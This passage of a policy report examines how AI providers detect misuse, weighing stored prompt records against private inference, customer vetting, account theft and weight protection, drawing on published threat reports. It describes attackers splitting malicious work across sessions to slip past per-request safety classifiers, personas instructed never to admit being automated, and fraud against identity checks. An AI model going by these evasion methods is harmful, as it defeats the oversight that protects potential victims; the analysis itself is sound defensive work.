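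However, Anthropic could not have identified the operation from the timing and size of requests alone. A software company running hundreds of agents might produce similar traffic, and so might a genuine security firm. In its summary of the case, Anthropic says it first saw suspicious activity and established what it was only through a later investigation. Over ten days the company worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It would have learned whom to notify from the text of the requests. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data, so software did much of the reading, although people presumably read the important parts.

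The records helped Anthropic stop and explain the campaign, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. The case is still better evidence than most because Anthropic published it about seven months before introducing the 30-day rule, so it was not defending that rule at the time.

### The operation against about 50 organisations

The September 2026 case comes from Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which the company released on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The attackers were Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They took student records from an education-technology company and citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They also got into a retailer's live systems and showed that they could change them.

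Besides delegating tasks among AI agents, the group ran separate workflows that examined foreign government networks, developed malware and searched security products for unknown flaws. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and some workflows kept running while the operators were away.

Anthropic says it banned the group's accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but it does not explain how it found the group. Outsiders cannot tell whether the first signal was a pattern across requests, a single blocked request or a tip. Help Net Security mentioned the operation in its November report on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), just after explaining that the older checks look at requests individually, so readers could take it as an example of what those checks miss. The attackers did spread their work over many sessions, but the case does not show that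 a check on one session would have missed them.

Such a check might have had a good chance of catching the group. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that a new session could resume with everything the campaign had gathered. The input to a classifier checking that session might then have included the targets and credentials along with the latest request. In the 2025 campaign, by contrast, the control software kept this context from the copies of Claude that did the work. The 2026 group also used Claude to write exploits and malware, which classifiers for single requests look for. Still, the group made substantial progress before Anthropic banned it, so whatever checks were running at the time were not enough on their own.

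### Where the first signal came from

Anthropic is somewhat more forthcoming about influence operations, in which people use fake accounts or fake news sites to sway public opinion. The Anthropic threat report describes nine, two of which began with outside tips. Investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, pointed to an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead to one in Kenya. Anthropic credits its "internal detections" for two more and its own investigations for the other five.

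Even an investigation may start from evidence other than customers' text. One of those five concerned a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic reports that it saw signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. Anyone could have seen that pattern on the public web.

The report also includes five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered potentially dangerous. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and that single request started the investigation. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity.

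| Case | What first revealed it, according to Anthropic | What that signal needed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The "sustained nature" of the attack | Perhaps only the number and timing of requests |
| Operation against about 50 organisations | No explanation | Unknown |
| Chikungunya grant application | A classifier blocked one request | Neither stored text nor a human reader |
| Influence operations in the Central African Republic and Kenya | Outside tips | Neither, on Anthropic's side |
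| Influence operations in Malaysia and by Russian state media | "Internal detections" | Unknown |
| Five other influence operations | Anthropic's own investigations | Probably stored text and people reading it, at least in part |

Anthropic does not clearly say that software comparing the text of many requests raised the first alarm in any of these cases. In its August risk report, it made that claim about several attacks through compromised customer accounts but described none of them. A full account of one of those attacks would be the best support for cross-request monitoring.

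### Attacks that checks on single requests missed

Some of the lesser-known cases in the threat report are better evidence than the operation against 50 organisations. An Iranian user built tools for spying on people inside Iran, using free accounts that belonged to 16 separate organisations on Anthropic's platform. The tools included a fake antivirus login page that sent stolen passwords to the user. Claude refused nine times out of ten when the user asked directly for something malicious, but Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user split the project into what looked like ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over smaller, later sessions.

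This is the closest Anthropic comes to measuring the problem, but it gives Claude's refusal rate only for the direct requests (90%), not for the divided ones. If Claude refused 80% of the divided requests, checking each request on its own is nearly good enough. If it refused 20%, such checks are close to useless against anyone who knows to split the work.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that it could use without Claude. Anthropic found the group through its own investigations, so examining sessions together probably helped, though too late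 to prevent much of the work.

Anthropic notes that a Russian buyer of goods with both military and civilian uses made requests for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers' names that each seemed mundane, so there was hardly anything to block. The combination of requests exposed the buyer, but it included briefings to the buyer's director that openly described the aim of evading European trade controls. Those briefings alone would have been enough to understand the scheme, so the case supports looking for individual revealing documents as much as it supports comparing many requests.

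A network of fraudulent dating apps is harder to classify. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones over two weeks. According to Anthropic, the model's instructions resembled an ordinary companion app's, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange. But the instructions also barred the personas from admitting they were automated. A stricter check on single requests might have caught that, while also blocking some harmless role-play.

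In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who are Anthropic staff, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The accounts with the highest scores tended to ask for particular things, above all help with moving from one machine to another inside a network the user had already entered. The 54 accounts that asked for this help scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group. This result favours checking single requests, because a request of this kind is often recognisable by itself, except when the user is a penetration tester.

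Their other result supports keeping records. The group behind the 2025 campaign scored the maximum of 100, yet it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software chained the techniques together with little human help, which a list of individual techniques doesn't show. Single-request checks may therefore work reasonably well against the majority of dangerous users but least well against the most dangerous ones.

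The sample has two weaknesses for this purpose. Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to analyse, so an attacker whose text the company could not read was unlikely to appear in it. They also write that Anthropic found the accounts through both automated safeguards and investigations, but they don't say how many came from each. Those numbers would be better evidence of the value of stored text than any of the individual cases.

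### The three abilities a provider loses

A provider that gives up readable records can no longer see patterns across requests, have staff read flagged cases, or use the text of past attacks to improve its filters. The published cases give stronger evidence for some of these losses than for others.

There is good evidence that attackers divide their work across requests, but little evidence that comparing requests catches them in time. Provider-blind inference removes the ability to compare requests unless the TEE keeps a history. Customer-held records restore it for each customer, as far back as the scans reach. The 2025 campaign suggests that request timing and size can still expose a noisy attacker, but they would probably have done little to expose the Iranian user, whose sessions were small.

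Some very large operations also leave evidence in every request. The biggest attempt to train another model on Claude's answers, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 900 per account, which might not stand out. But the software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. Once Anthropic knew the wording, a filter could look for it in each request without any record of earlier ones.

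Human review mattered most in the chikungunya case. The classifier had already blocked the exchanges, so an automated system would have had no reason to do more. Anthropic investigated further because the application named a military research institute as the site of the work. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location and used a ZDR service to hide what the scientists wrote.

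The discovery shows that private service can conceal worrying use and how a provider may still find out. The platform's developers had their own accounts outside the ZDR service, where they described their customers and their annoyance at Claude's refusals. If those accounts had been private too, Anthropic would have known much less. With customer-held records, the flagged text would have gone to the platform, which had the least interest in reporting it. With provider-blind inference, the TEE could have blocked the grant application, but nobody would have learned who was behind it unless the program released that information.

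The review had limited effect, though. The platform's operator regained access within days, and its users kept reaching Anthropic's models through companies with ZDR. Anthropic shared what it learned with governments and other AI companies, but the research on the virus continued, with Claude helping to edit its outputs.

The third loss is the provider's ability to learn from past attacks, which is well documented. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building early-warning systems for autonomous ones. Guru and colleagues report that their analysis led Anthropic to update its classifiers and to watch for behaviour typical of the riskiest accounts. Customer-held records do not make up for this loss, because EFS rules out training on the text. Provider-blind inference does not make up for it either.

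The loss is only partial, because a provider can study misuse by users whose requests it can read and apply the improved filter to everyone. The Iranian tools came from free accounts, for example, and a classifier that Anthropic improved after studying them could also run inside a TEE. This works as long as attackers behave similarly on private and ordinary accounts. Theft of a company's credentials is an exception, since large companies are the most likely to have private service.

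Storing text also lets a provider search old traffic for things it had not thought to look for at the time. Anthropic reports that it recently searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. A real-time check could not have done this, because Anthropic decided what to look for only afterwards. The result also illustrates a drawback of such searches, since most of the researchers whose work turned up were doing nothing dangerous.

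### Figures the developers could publish

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their monitoring systems without saying how well they work. Anthropic's September announcement of EFS gave no detection rate, with or without stored text, and OpenAI's August preview gave none either. Neither announcement included a false-alarm rate or an independent test, nor did Help Net Security's report on the EFS beta. The Next Web noted in August that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim to find patterns without its staff reading the text, at least until the company published its promised technical paper. Those who think less visibility is enough have not provided such figures either, and the abstract of Tetali's talk contains no measurements.

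The companies already have what they need to produce figures. A developer could take the stored traffic of accounts that its investigators have confirmed as malicious, mix it with the traffic of many harmless accounts, and then:

1. run its detection software on each request alone
2. run it again on everything an account did in one day, one week and 30 days
3. adjust each version so that all of them raise the same number of false alarms
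4. report what share of the malicious accounts each version caught, and how long after the first malicious request

The results would show whether history helps detect misuse and how much is needed. If a week of history caught nearly as much as a month, Anthropic would have trouble justifying 30 days. If detection kept improving up to 30 days, critics of the rule would have a much weaker case.

Any such test needs to measure false alarms, because most users are harmless. Suppose our bank has 10,000 employees who use Claude, and the software judges each person's activity once a day, or 300,000 judgements a month. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand, the security team gets 300 false alarms a month, and any alert about a real thief is mixed in with them. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, the team gets three. A company could truthfully say that its system catches 95% of attacks in both cases,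 but the team would have time to investigate each alert properly only in the second.

Attackers would learn little from an overall detection rate beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI have already announced, which is that they look for patterns across requests. Publishing exact thresholds would help attackers, and the companies might object to publishing an overall rate on the same grounds.

A test on past cases has a more serious flaw. The confirmed attackers are the ones existing methods found, so the test would favour those methods and leave out anyone who escaped them. The threat report has the same problem, because Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Anthropic released the report nine days after announcing EFS and concluded in the biology section that safe access to such capabilities needs some data retention. That may be right, but the cases cannot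 show how much misuse goes unseen on accounts Anthropic cannot read.

To estimate that, someone would have to plant attacks, much as Dragos planted secrets to find leaking providers. Outside testers could open accounts under ordinary logging, ZDR, customer-held records and provider-blind inference, and try the same harmless imitation of an attack split across many requests on each. The provider's safety team would not know which accounts belonged to the testers. The testers could also finish one attack in an afternoon and spread another over three weeks, then compare how well each was detected to learn how long a period the monitoring covers.

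## Whether vetting keeps dangerous users out

A provider that stops reading a customer's text has to rely more on knowing who the customer is. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* is the fullest public description of how a provider checks this. It covers a scheme that lets security professionals use Claude with fewer cyber safeguards. The scheme has three tiers: Defense Access for everyday security work, Red Team Access for penetration testing and writing exploits, and Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids.

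All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A freelance researcher with a passport and a paid plan may therefore get a Mythos model with that tier's safeguards.

### What a check can establish

An individual applicant must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. Persona, which OpenAI has also used for identity checks, does the verification.

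For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of the applicant's line of work. A testing firm can offer an accreditation in its own name or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A company's in-house team gives its size and its leader's name, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and shows certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

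Evidence such as an accreditation is much harder to fake than anything a user can type. Fortune (2025) reported that the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign posed as a legitimate cybersecurity firm, which they did by simply telling Claude they were one. Getting an accreditation in a firm's name would have taken them much more effort.

Vetting establishes an applicant's identity, business and country on the day of the application, but not who will use the account later. Biometric Update, a trade publication, treats checking the current user as the job of a separate sign-in control.

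Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers. These may reveal a conviction, but no check establishes what an employee intends. Anthropic also caps approved users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, and a customer can add only members of the team it named in its application.

Anthropic knows even less about its customers' own customers, so it restricts what those clients can do. A security firm can get approval for a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and clients receive only finished work. It can also build a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but only if data retention is on. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model.

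By default, Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme. However, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme with zero data retention (ZDR) for work on their own systems. Under that exception, our bank's penetration testers could keep their Mythos conversations private, but Anthropic's list of Covered Models excludes Mythos from the temporary ZDR option. The bank would have to ask Anthropic which rule applies.

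### False identities and resold access

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned.

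The fraudsters most often got their accounts through Anthropic's programs for education, security research and startups. Like trusted access, these programs are meant to make access easier for people the company wants to help. Anthropic has since strengthened its verification for all three.

Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies mainly through network addresses, payment methods and other data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A provider that could not read the text would still have much of this evidence, unless it also hid users' network addresses from itself, as Apple does. But Anthropic also needed the text, because it relied on the structure and subject matter of the prompts to distinguish the campaigns from normal use.

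Smaller resellers work in much the same way. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports on a service that researchers at the identity company Okta investigated. Poison Claude routed its customers' requests through Amazon accounts, using the $100 in free cloud credits that came with each one, and charged 5 to 15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users. The provider would have seen only the reseller's accounts, not the names of the people using them. Okta notes that some people use such services for privacy, but the operator can read every prompt.

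Poison Claude sold access to Opus and Sonnet models, for which Amazon and Anthropic do little vetting. The evidence that resellers also get past checks on businesses is weaker. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that Chinese resellers register shell companies abroad, some in the United States, and use their names to get business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. The article relays a South Korean newspaper's account, which is partly based on reporting by The Information. The claim is plausible because a shell company has a genuine name, address and registration number.

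Individuals can hire somebody to pass an identity check for them. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* describes intermediaries who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles and recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, some of them construction workers, to verify Claude accounts for the owners. This Russian report is a weak source because it relies on a Telegram channel, but the method would defeat even a properly run check. The selfie matches the passport because both belong to the recruit, who then leaves the account to somebody else.

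### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over a vetted customer's account doesn't need to pass vetting. Thieves usually do this with an infostealer, a malicious program that copies passwords and login sessions from an infected computer. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) relays Anthropic's warning that thieves had used stolen sessions to enter Claude accounts and consume their owners' usage quotas.

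A session token keeps a user signed in after they enter a password. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, explains that a thief who copies a valid token takes over the existing session and skips the login screen and the second sign-in step. Chavanne also reports that Okta analysed one batch of stolen data that a user had posted on Telegram. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of working login tokens for services including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, as well as several dozen API keys. Many of the tokens were for general accounts, so the batch does not show how many thieves wanted access to AI.

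Criminals can also choose their victims by employer. Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) describes a shop, discovered by the security company Hudson Rock, where buyers can search stolen data in plain language for, say, remote access to a healthcare provider. For $9 the shop offered data from a computer in a defence contractor's household, including corporate logins and the family's banking information. Hudson Rock confirmed that some of the data was genuine and less than a day old, but did not verify any purchases. A buyer could presumably search the same way for employees of a bank that has private AI access.

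Thieves also resell AI access directly. According to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview, Google's threat researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some promised a free replacement if the AI company blocked the account. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting customers' credentials from public sources and using them to enter AI accounts. Microsoft named members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, so it would not have been able to tell where a user really was from the customer account they were using.

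Some thieves use stolen accounts for attacks. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from several victims. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### A restricted model that leaked through a supplier

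In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. They kept using the model, but reportedly not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

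David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access. That is a good reason to expect leaks, but this one came through a supplier's systems, not through any of the 40. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model.

The case is still the best-documented failure of access control on a Mythos-class model. The Discord group would have got in even if Anthropic had vetted its 40 customers perfectly. A provider that plans to vet customers strictly needs to vet its own contractors just as strictly.

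### An invented example

A small calculation can compare the two routes, fraud at the entry check and theft afterwards. The numbers are invented. Suppose that N = 10,000 people or organisations apply for trusted access and p = 0.1% of them, or 10, are malicious. Vetting refuses v = 90% of the malicious ones, so one gets through. To keep the example simple, it approves everyone who is honest. During the following year, thieves take over c = 1% of the approved accounts, about 100 of them. The number of accounts in the wrong hands is then about

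Np(1 − v) + Nc = 1 + 100 = 101.

If thieves take over only 0.01% of accounts, the result is 1 + 1 = 2. The table also shows this calculation for an intermediate rate and for a provider that approves everybody.

| Share of accounts that thieves take over in a year | Bad accounts without vetting | Bad accounts with vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 2 |

Vetting removes 9 of the 110 bad accounts at the highest theft rate and 9 of 11 at the lowest. At the highest rate, a flawless entry check would remove only one more. Account security can therefore matter more than the entry check, and it also affects what share of bad accounts the check removes. Stolen accounts and malicious applicants who pass vetting contribute equally when the theft rate c equals p(1 − v), which is 0.01% here. Above that rate, halving thefts removes more bad accounts than halving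 the number of malicious applicants the provider misses.

The calculation treats every bad account as equally dangerous, which favours the case for account security. Many thieves only want cheap access, whereas a person who gets through an identity check to ask about virology probably wants the information itself. If only one thief in a hundred meant serious harm, the top row would contain one dangerous thief and one dangerous applicant, and the two controls would matter equally.

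The calculation also assumes that each malicious person applies only once. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. If the attempts were independent, someone with a 10% chance of passing each time would have about a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷). The attempts wouldn't be independent if Anthropic recognised a reused passport, so a determined fraudster would need a supply of borrowed ones.

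The size of the example is realistic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported in April that OpenAI was expanding its cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The theft rate matters most, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives one in its pages on these programmes. Approved accounts may well be stolen more often than ordinary ones, since they are worth more to a buyer.

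### Protecting an account after approval

Both companies have tightened account security along with vetting. OpenAI gave existing individual members of its cyber programme until 1 October 2026 to add the physical security key that Daybreak Blue now requires. Such keys also make hijacked accounts harder to resell, according to an article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. OpenAI's announcement of the rule set a lighter requirement for organisations, which can declare that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

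A security key protects sign-in, but it does not help once an infostealer has copied an open session, unless the provider also keeps sessions short or ties them to one device. Programs that call the model through an API can't rely on a security key, because no one is there to tap it.

Anthropic addresses the second problem by requiring approved organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends that software prove its identity to get a short-lived credential each time. A seven-day limit would have cut the ShinyHunters affiliate's three weeks to one at most, unless the thief was still inside the victim's network and could collect the replacement key.

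For the two higher tiers, Anthropic also requires organisations to have staff work on devices the organisation controls and to restrict outgoing network traffic. The device requirement would have ruled out the defence contractor's household computer. Defense Access has no such requirement, and individuals work on their own devices. Organisations declare that they meet these conditions, and Anthropic describes automatic checks only for some of them, such as whether a workspace still allows long-lived keys.

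Private service makes these precautions more important. A provider that keeps readable records may notice unusual activity in a bank's account, as Anthropic says it has done several times. With ZDR, a thief can keep using the account longer unless something else reveals the theft. A provider that requires security keys and short-lived credentials for dangerous capabilities therefore has at least as good a reason to require them for private service.

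### People whom vetting wrongly refuses

The requirements that stop fraudsters also stop honest people who lack the right credentials. Only organisations can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. A skilled tester who works alone can't qualify, whatever her record. She can get Defense Access, but it does not cover penetration testing.

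Vetting can also exclude people by nationality, location or age. Life.ru reports that Russians began complaining on 29 October that Claude had blocked their accounts after checking their passports, and that some of them lived permanently abroad and had paid subscriptions. If that is right, a Russian living in Berlin can lose access even though someone in Moscow who pays a stand-in to pass the check may keep it, at least for a while. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI says that Daybreak is not available in every region and that applicants under 18 cannot join.

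Some refusals are mistakes. OpenAI admitted in the same guide that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and told them to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. A person who loses every registered security key and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

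Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted security work by approved users in every tier while it reduces false positives. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Neither company publishes how many honest applicants it turns away. In the invented example, refusing 2% of honest applicants would exclude about 200 of them to stop 9 malicious ones. That could be justified for access to a model that writes working exploits, since those refused can still use the ordinary models. It is much harder to justify for privacy, which the 200 need for their everyday work. Wybitul lists unequal access among the unavoidable drawbacks of vetting and hopes that better verification will reduce it.

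### Government customers

A defence ministry is easy to identify, though Anthropic still asks a government red team for its leader's name, its approximate size and evidence of its skills. The concern is what the state may do with the model, and whether the provider can see that use when the work is classified.

The most detailed public terms are in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which covers the use of its models in the Pentagon's classified systems. The agreement, announced on 28 February, bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

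OpenAI plans to enforce those limits itself. The models stay in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on a drone. OpenAI also operates and updates the classifiers, which it says will let it verify independently that nobody crosses the limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

This arrangement is the reverse of private service, although the customer's material is more secret than any bank's. The reviewers work for the provider and hold the clearance that the customer requires, which solves the reviewer problem in a way that neither Enterprise Frontier Safeguards nor Private Safety Processing does. OpenAI does not specify whether those reviewers can open flagged conversations or only advise on the system. If they cannot open them, they would depend on the classifiers and on what officials chose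 to tell them.

Classifiers would also have trouble applying the limits. A request to match a list of telephone numbers to location records looks the same whether the numbers belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. Whether it is legal depends on who the people are and what authority the analyst has. Classifiers would have the same trouble with the penetration testers, but a bank can register the systems its testers may attack, while an intelligence agency is unlikely to give a supplier a list of its targets.

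The contract also allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so that clause might restrict less if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI replies that the agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was made, so later changes would not loosen it. The extract OpenAI published gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control specifies no date.

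Two days after the announcement, OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance, which rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government buys from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The quick revision suggests the first version had not settled the surveillance question.

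Anthropic had refused a deal with the Pentagon shortly before. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Anthropic held to its position on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said it would challenge any such label in court.

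Accounts differ on how OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms compare. Tom's Hardware calls the conditions the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI "functionally identical" to those Anthropic had wanted. Engadget quotes a claim that Anthropic was offered the same compromise and rejected it. OpenAI says its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. An outsider can't settle this without the full contracts.

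The Pentagon's side can reasonably argue that in a democracy, courts and legislators decide what the military may lawfully do, and a software supplier has no mandate to add its own rules. This argument is strongest when courts and legislators can see what the military is doing. Classification hides much of that activity from the public, so the provider's staff may be among the few outsiders able to notice abuse, though secrecy law would probably prevent them from describing it publicly.

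OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The government's treatment of Anthropic shows what a supplier may risk by refusing it. A provider that could not read the text would be in an even weaker position, because it would not know that there was anything to object to. For government customers, the identity check therefore does almost nothing, and provider-blind inference would remove the main technical means of enforcing the limits. This weakens the argument that governments should get private service first because they are the easiest customers to vet.

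### Legal duties to check customers

Banks are the usual model for customer checks, and Wybitul refers to the international standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up to fight money laundering. Under those standards, a bank must verify who its customer is and who ultimately owns or controls that customer. It must also understand the account's purpose and keep watching its transactions for anything that doesn't fit.

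Anthropic's published requirements for organisations cover only some of the checks a bank makes. Anthropic asks for a registration number, but the requirements do not mention owners, and the question about owners is the one that might expose a shell company. Anthropic does ask applicants to its cyber programme to describe their work, and it keeps their records by default, so those customers face something close to a bank's full set of checks. A customer with provider-blind inference would face only the identity check.

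The United States came close to imposing a similar duty on cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity requirement was based on an earlier order. The rule would have covered customers who rent computing power, but mostly not those who send prompts to a finished model, so it would have done little about the misuse that Anthropic describes.

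The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It does not require them to identify their customers, though they could choose vetting as one way to reduce a risk. Anthropic's help page on identity verification lists compliance with "legal obligations" as one reason for the checks but does not name the obligations.

Governments sometimes take part in vetting without such a law. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, which presumably knows more than Anthropic about who is authorised to test a power grid. The government's involvement could catch a front company whose paperwork is in order. It also gives one government influence over which organisations, including foreign ones, can use the strongest cyber tools.

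A law requiring AI companies to check identities would make it harder for a provider to attract customers by asking fewer questions. It would also turn away people without identity documents, even when they wanted AI for harmless everyday uses. If the law copied only the identity checks from the banking rules, it would address the one malicious applicant in the invented example but not the hundred stolen accounts. Rules on security keys, short-lived credentials and quick reporting of stolen accounts would do more about account theft, and providers could follow them without reading anyone's prompts.

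## Whether protecting model weights requires hiding prompts

Someone who steals an account can use a model only until the provider closes the account, but someone who copies the model's weights can run it indefinitely on their own machines, without the provider's safeguards. AI developers want confidential inference partly to prevent such copying.

A developer can seal its weights inside protected hardware and still read every prompt, although the same hardware can also hide prompts. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that if a developer decrypts its weights only inside a private cloud, a thief who wants them has to break the same protections that secure users' queries. If protecting weights required hiding prompts, the case for private inference without vetting would be much stronger, because a developer that read its customers' text would be leaving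 its own model exposed.

### Three parties and two secrets

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, meaning whoever runs the computers. If our bank uses Claude on a rented cloud, Anthropic owns the model, the bank owns the data and the cloud company provides the service. Anthropic wants to keep its weights secret from the other two, and the bank wants the same for its merger agreement. The cloud company wants to assure both that it can see neither the weights nor the agreement.

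The paper sets separate requirements for protecting prompts and weights. For prompts, it requires something like an end-to-end encrypted channel between the bank and the model. It also recommends that the bank be able to check which program handles its text and confirm that the program does not save, copy or log it. Without these checks, the text may still be confidential, but the bank has to trust the developer. For weights, the developer needs to check the program that receives them, but the bank does not need to check anything.

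Weight protection and prompt privacy also guard against different adversaries. A developer protecting its weights worries about hackers, cloud staff, customers and perhaps a few of its own employees, while a bank that wants provider-blind inference is guarding against the developer itself. A program that copied every prompt into the developer's logs would be acceptable for protecting weights, as long as it never released the weights.

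| | The provider can read prompts | The provider cannot read prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary protection for weights | Most AI services | Protected hardware running an open-weight model, where there is no secret to keep |
| Weights sealed in a TEE | Anthropic's 2025 design, if its API server is an ordinary machine | A secret model and the customer's text, both readable only inside TEEs |

### How Anthropic's loader protects weights

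Anthropic published a design that accompanied the white paper in June 2025, and it shows how a developer could protect its weights and keep reading prompts. Most of the software that runs Claude changes often, so Anthropic did not want the security of the weights to depend on it. It put the sensitive work in a small program, the trusted loader, on a separate virtual machine. To the rest of the system the loader looks like an accelerator chip. It works roughly like this:

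1. The key server checks the loader's attestation and releases the keys.
2. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the real accelerator. It never releases them in any other way.
3. The ordinary software sends the loader an encrypted prompt and a program to run on the accelerator.
4. The loader accepts the program only if Anthropic's build server has signed it, which it does only for code that several engineers have reviewed.
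5. The loader decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

An intruder who took over the ordinary software could ask the model questions but could not copy the weights. The signature in step 4 matters because the intruder could otherwise send the accelerator a program that reads the weights out.

Before any of this, the API server has processed the readable prompt and encrypted it again. Anthropic could run its classifiers there and save a copy of the prompt for 30 days without making the weights any less safe. Anthropic calls the design a sketch and says it is too soon to predict what features might result.

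Not all accelerators supported confidential computing in 2025, and the features for sharing encrypted memory with them were not well established. Anthropic therefore planned to rely on its cloud companies for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. This gap in the design matters more for prompts than for weights. A developer can reasonably accept it for its weights, since it chooses the cloud company and can write security into the contract. A bank that wanted proof that its prompts were private would still have to trust Anthropic and its cloud companies.

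### What RAND's security levels ask for

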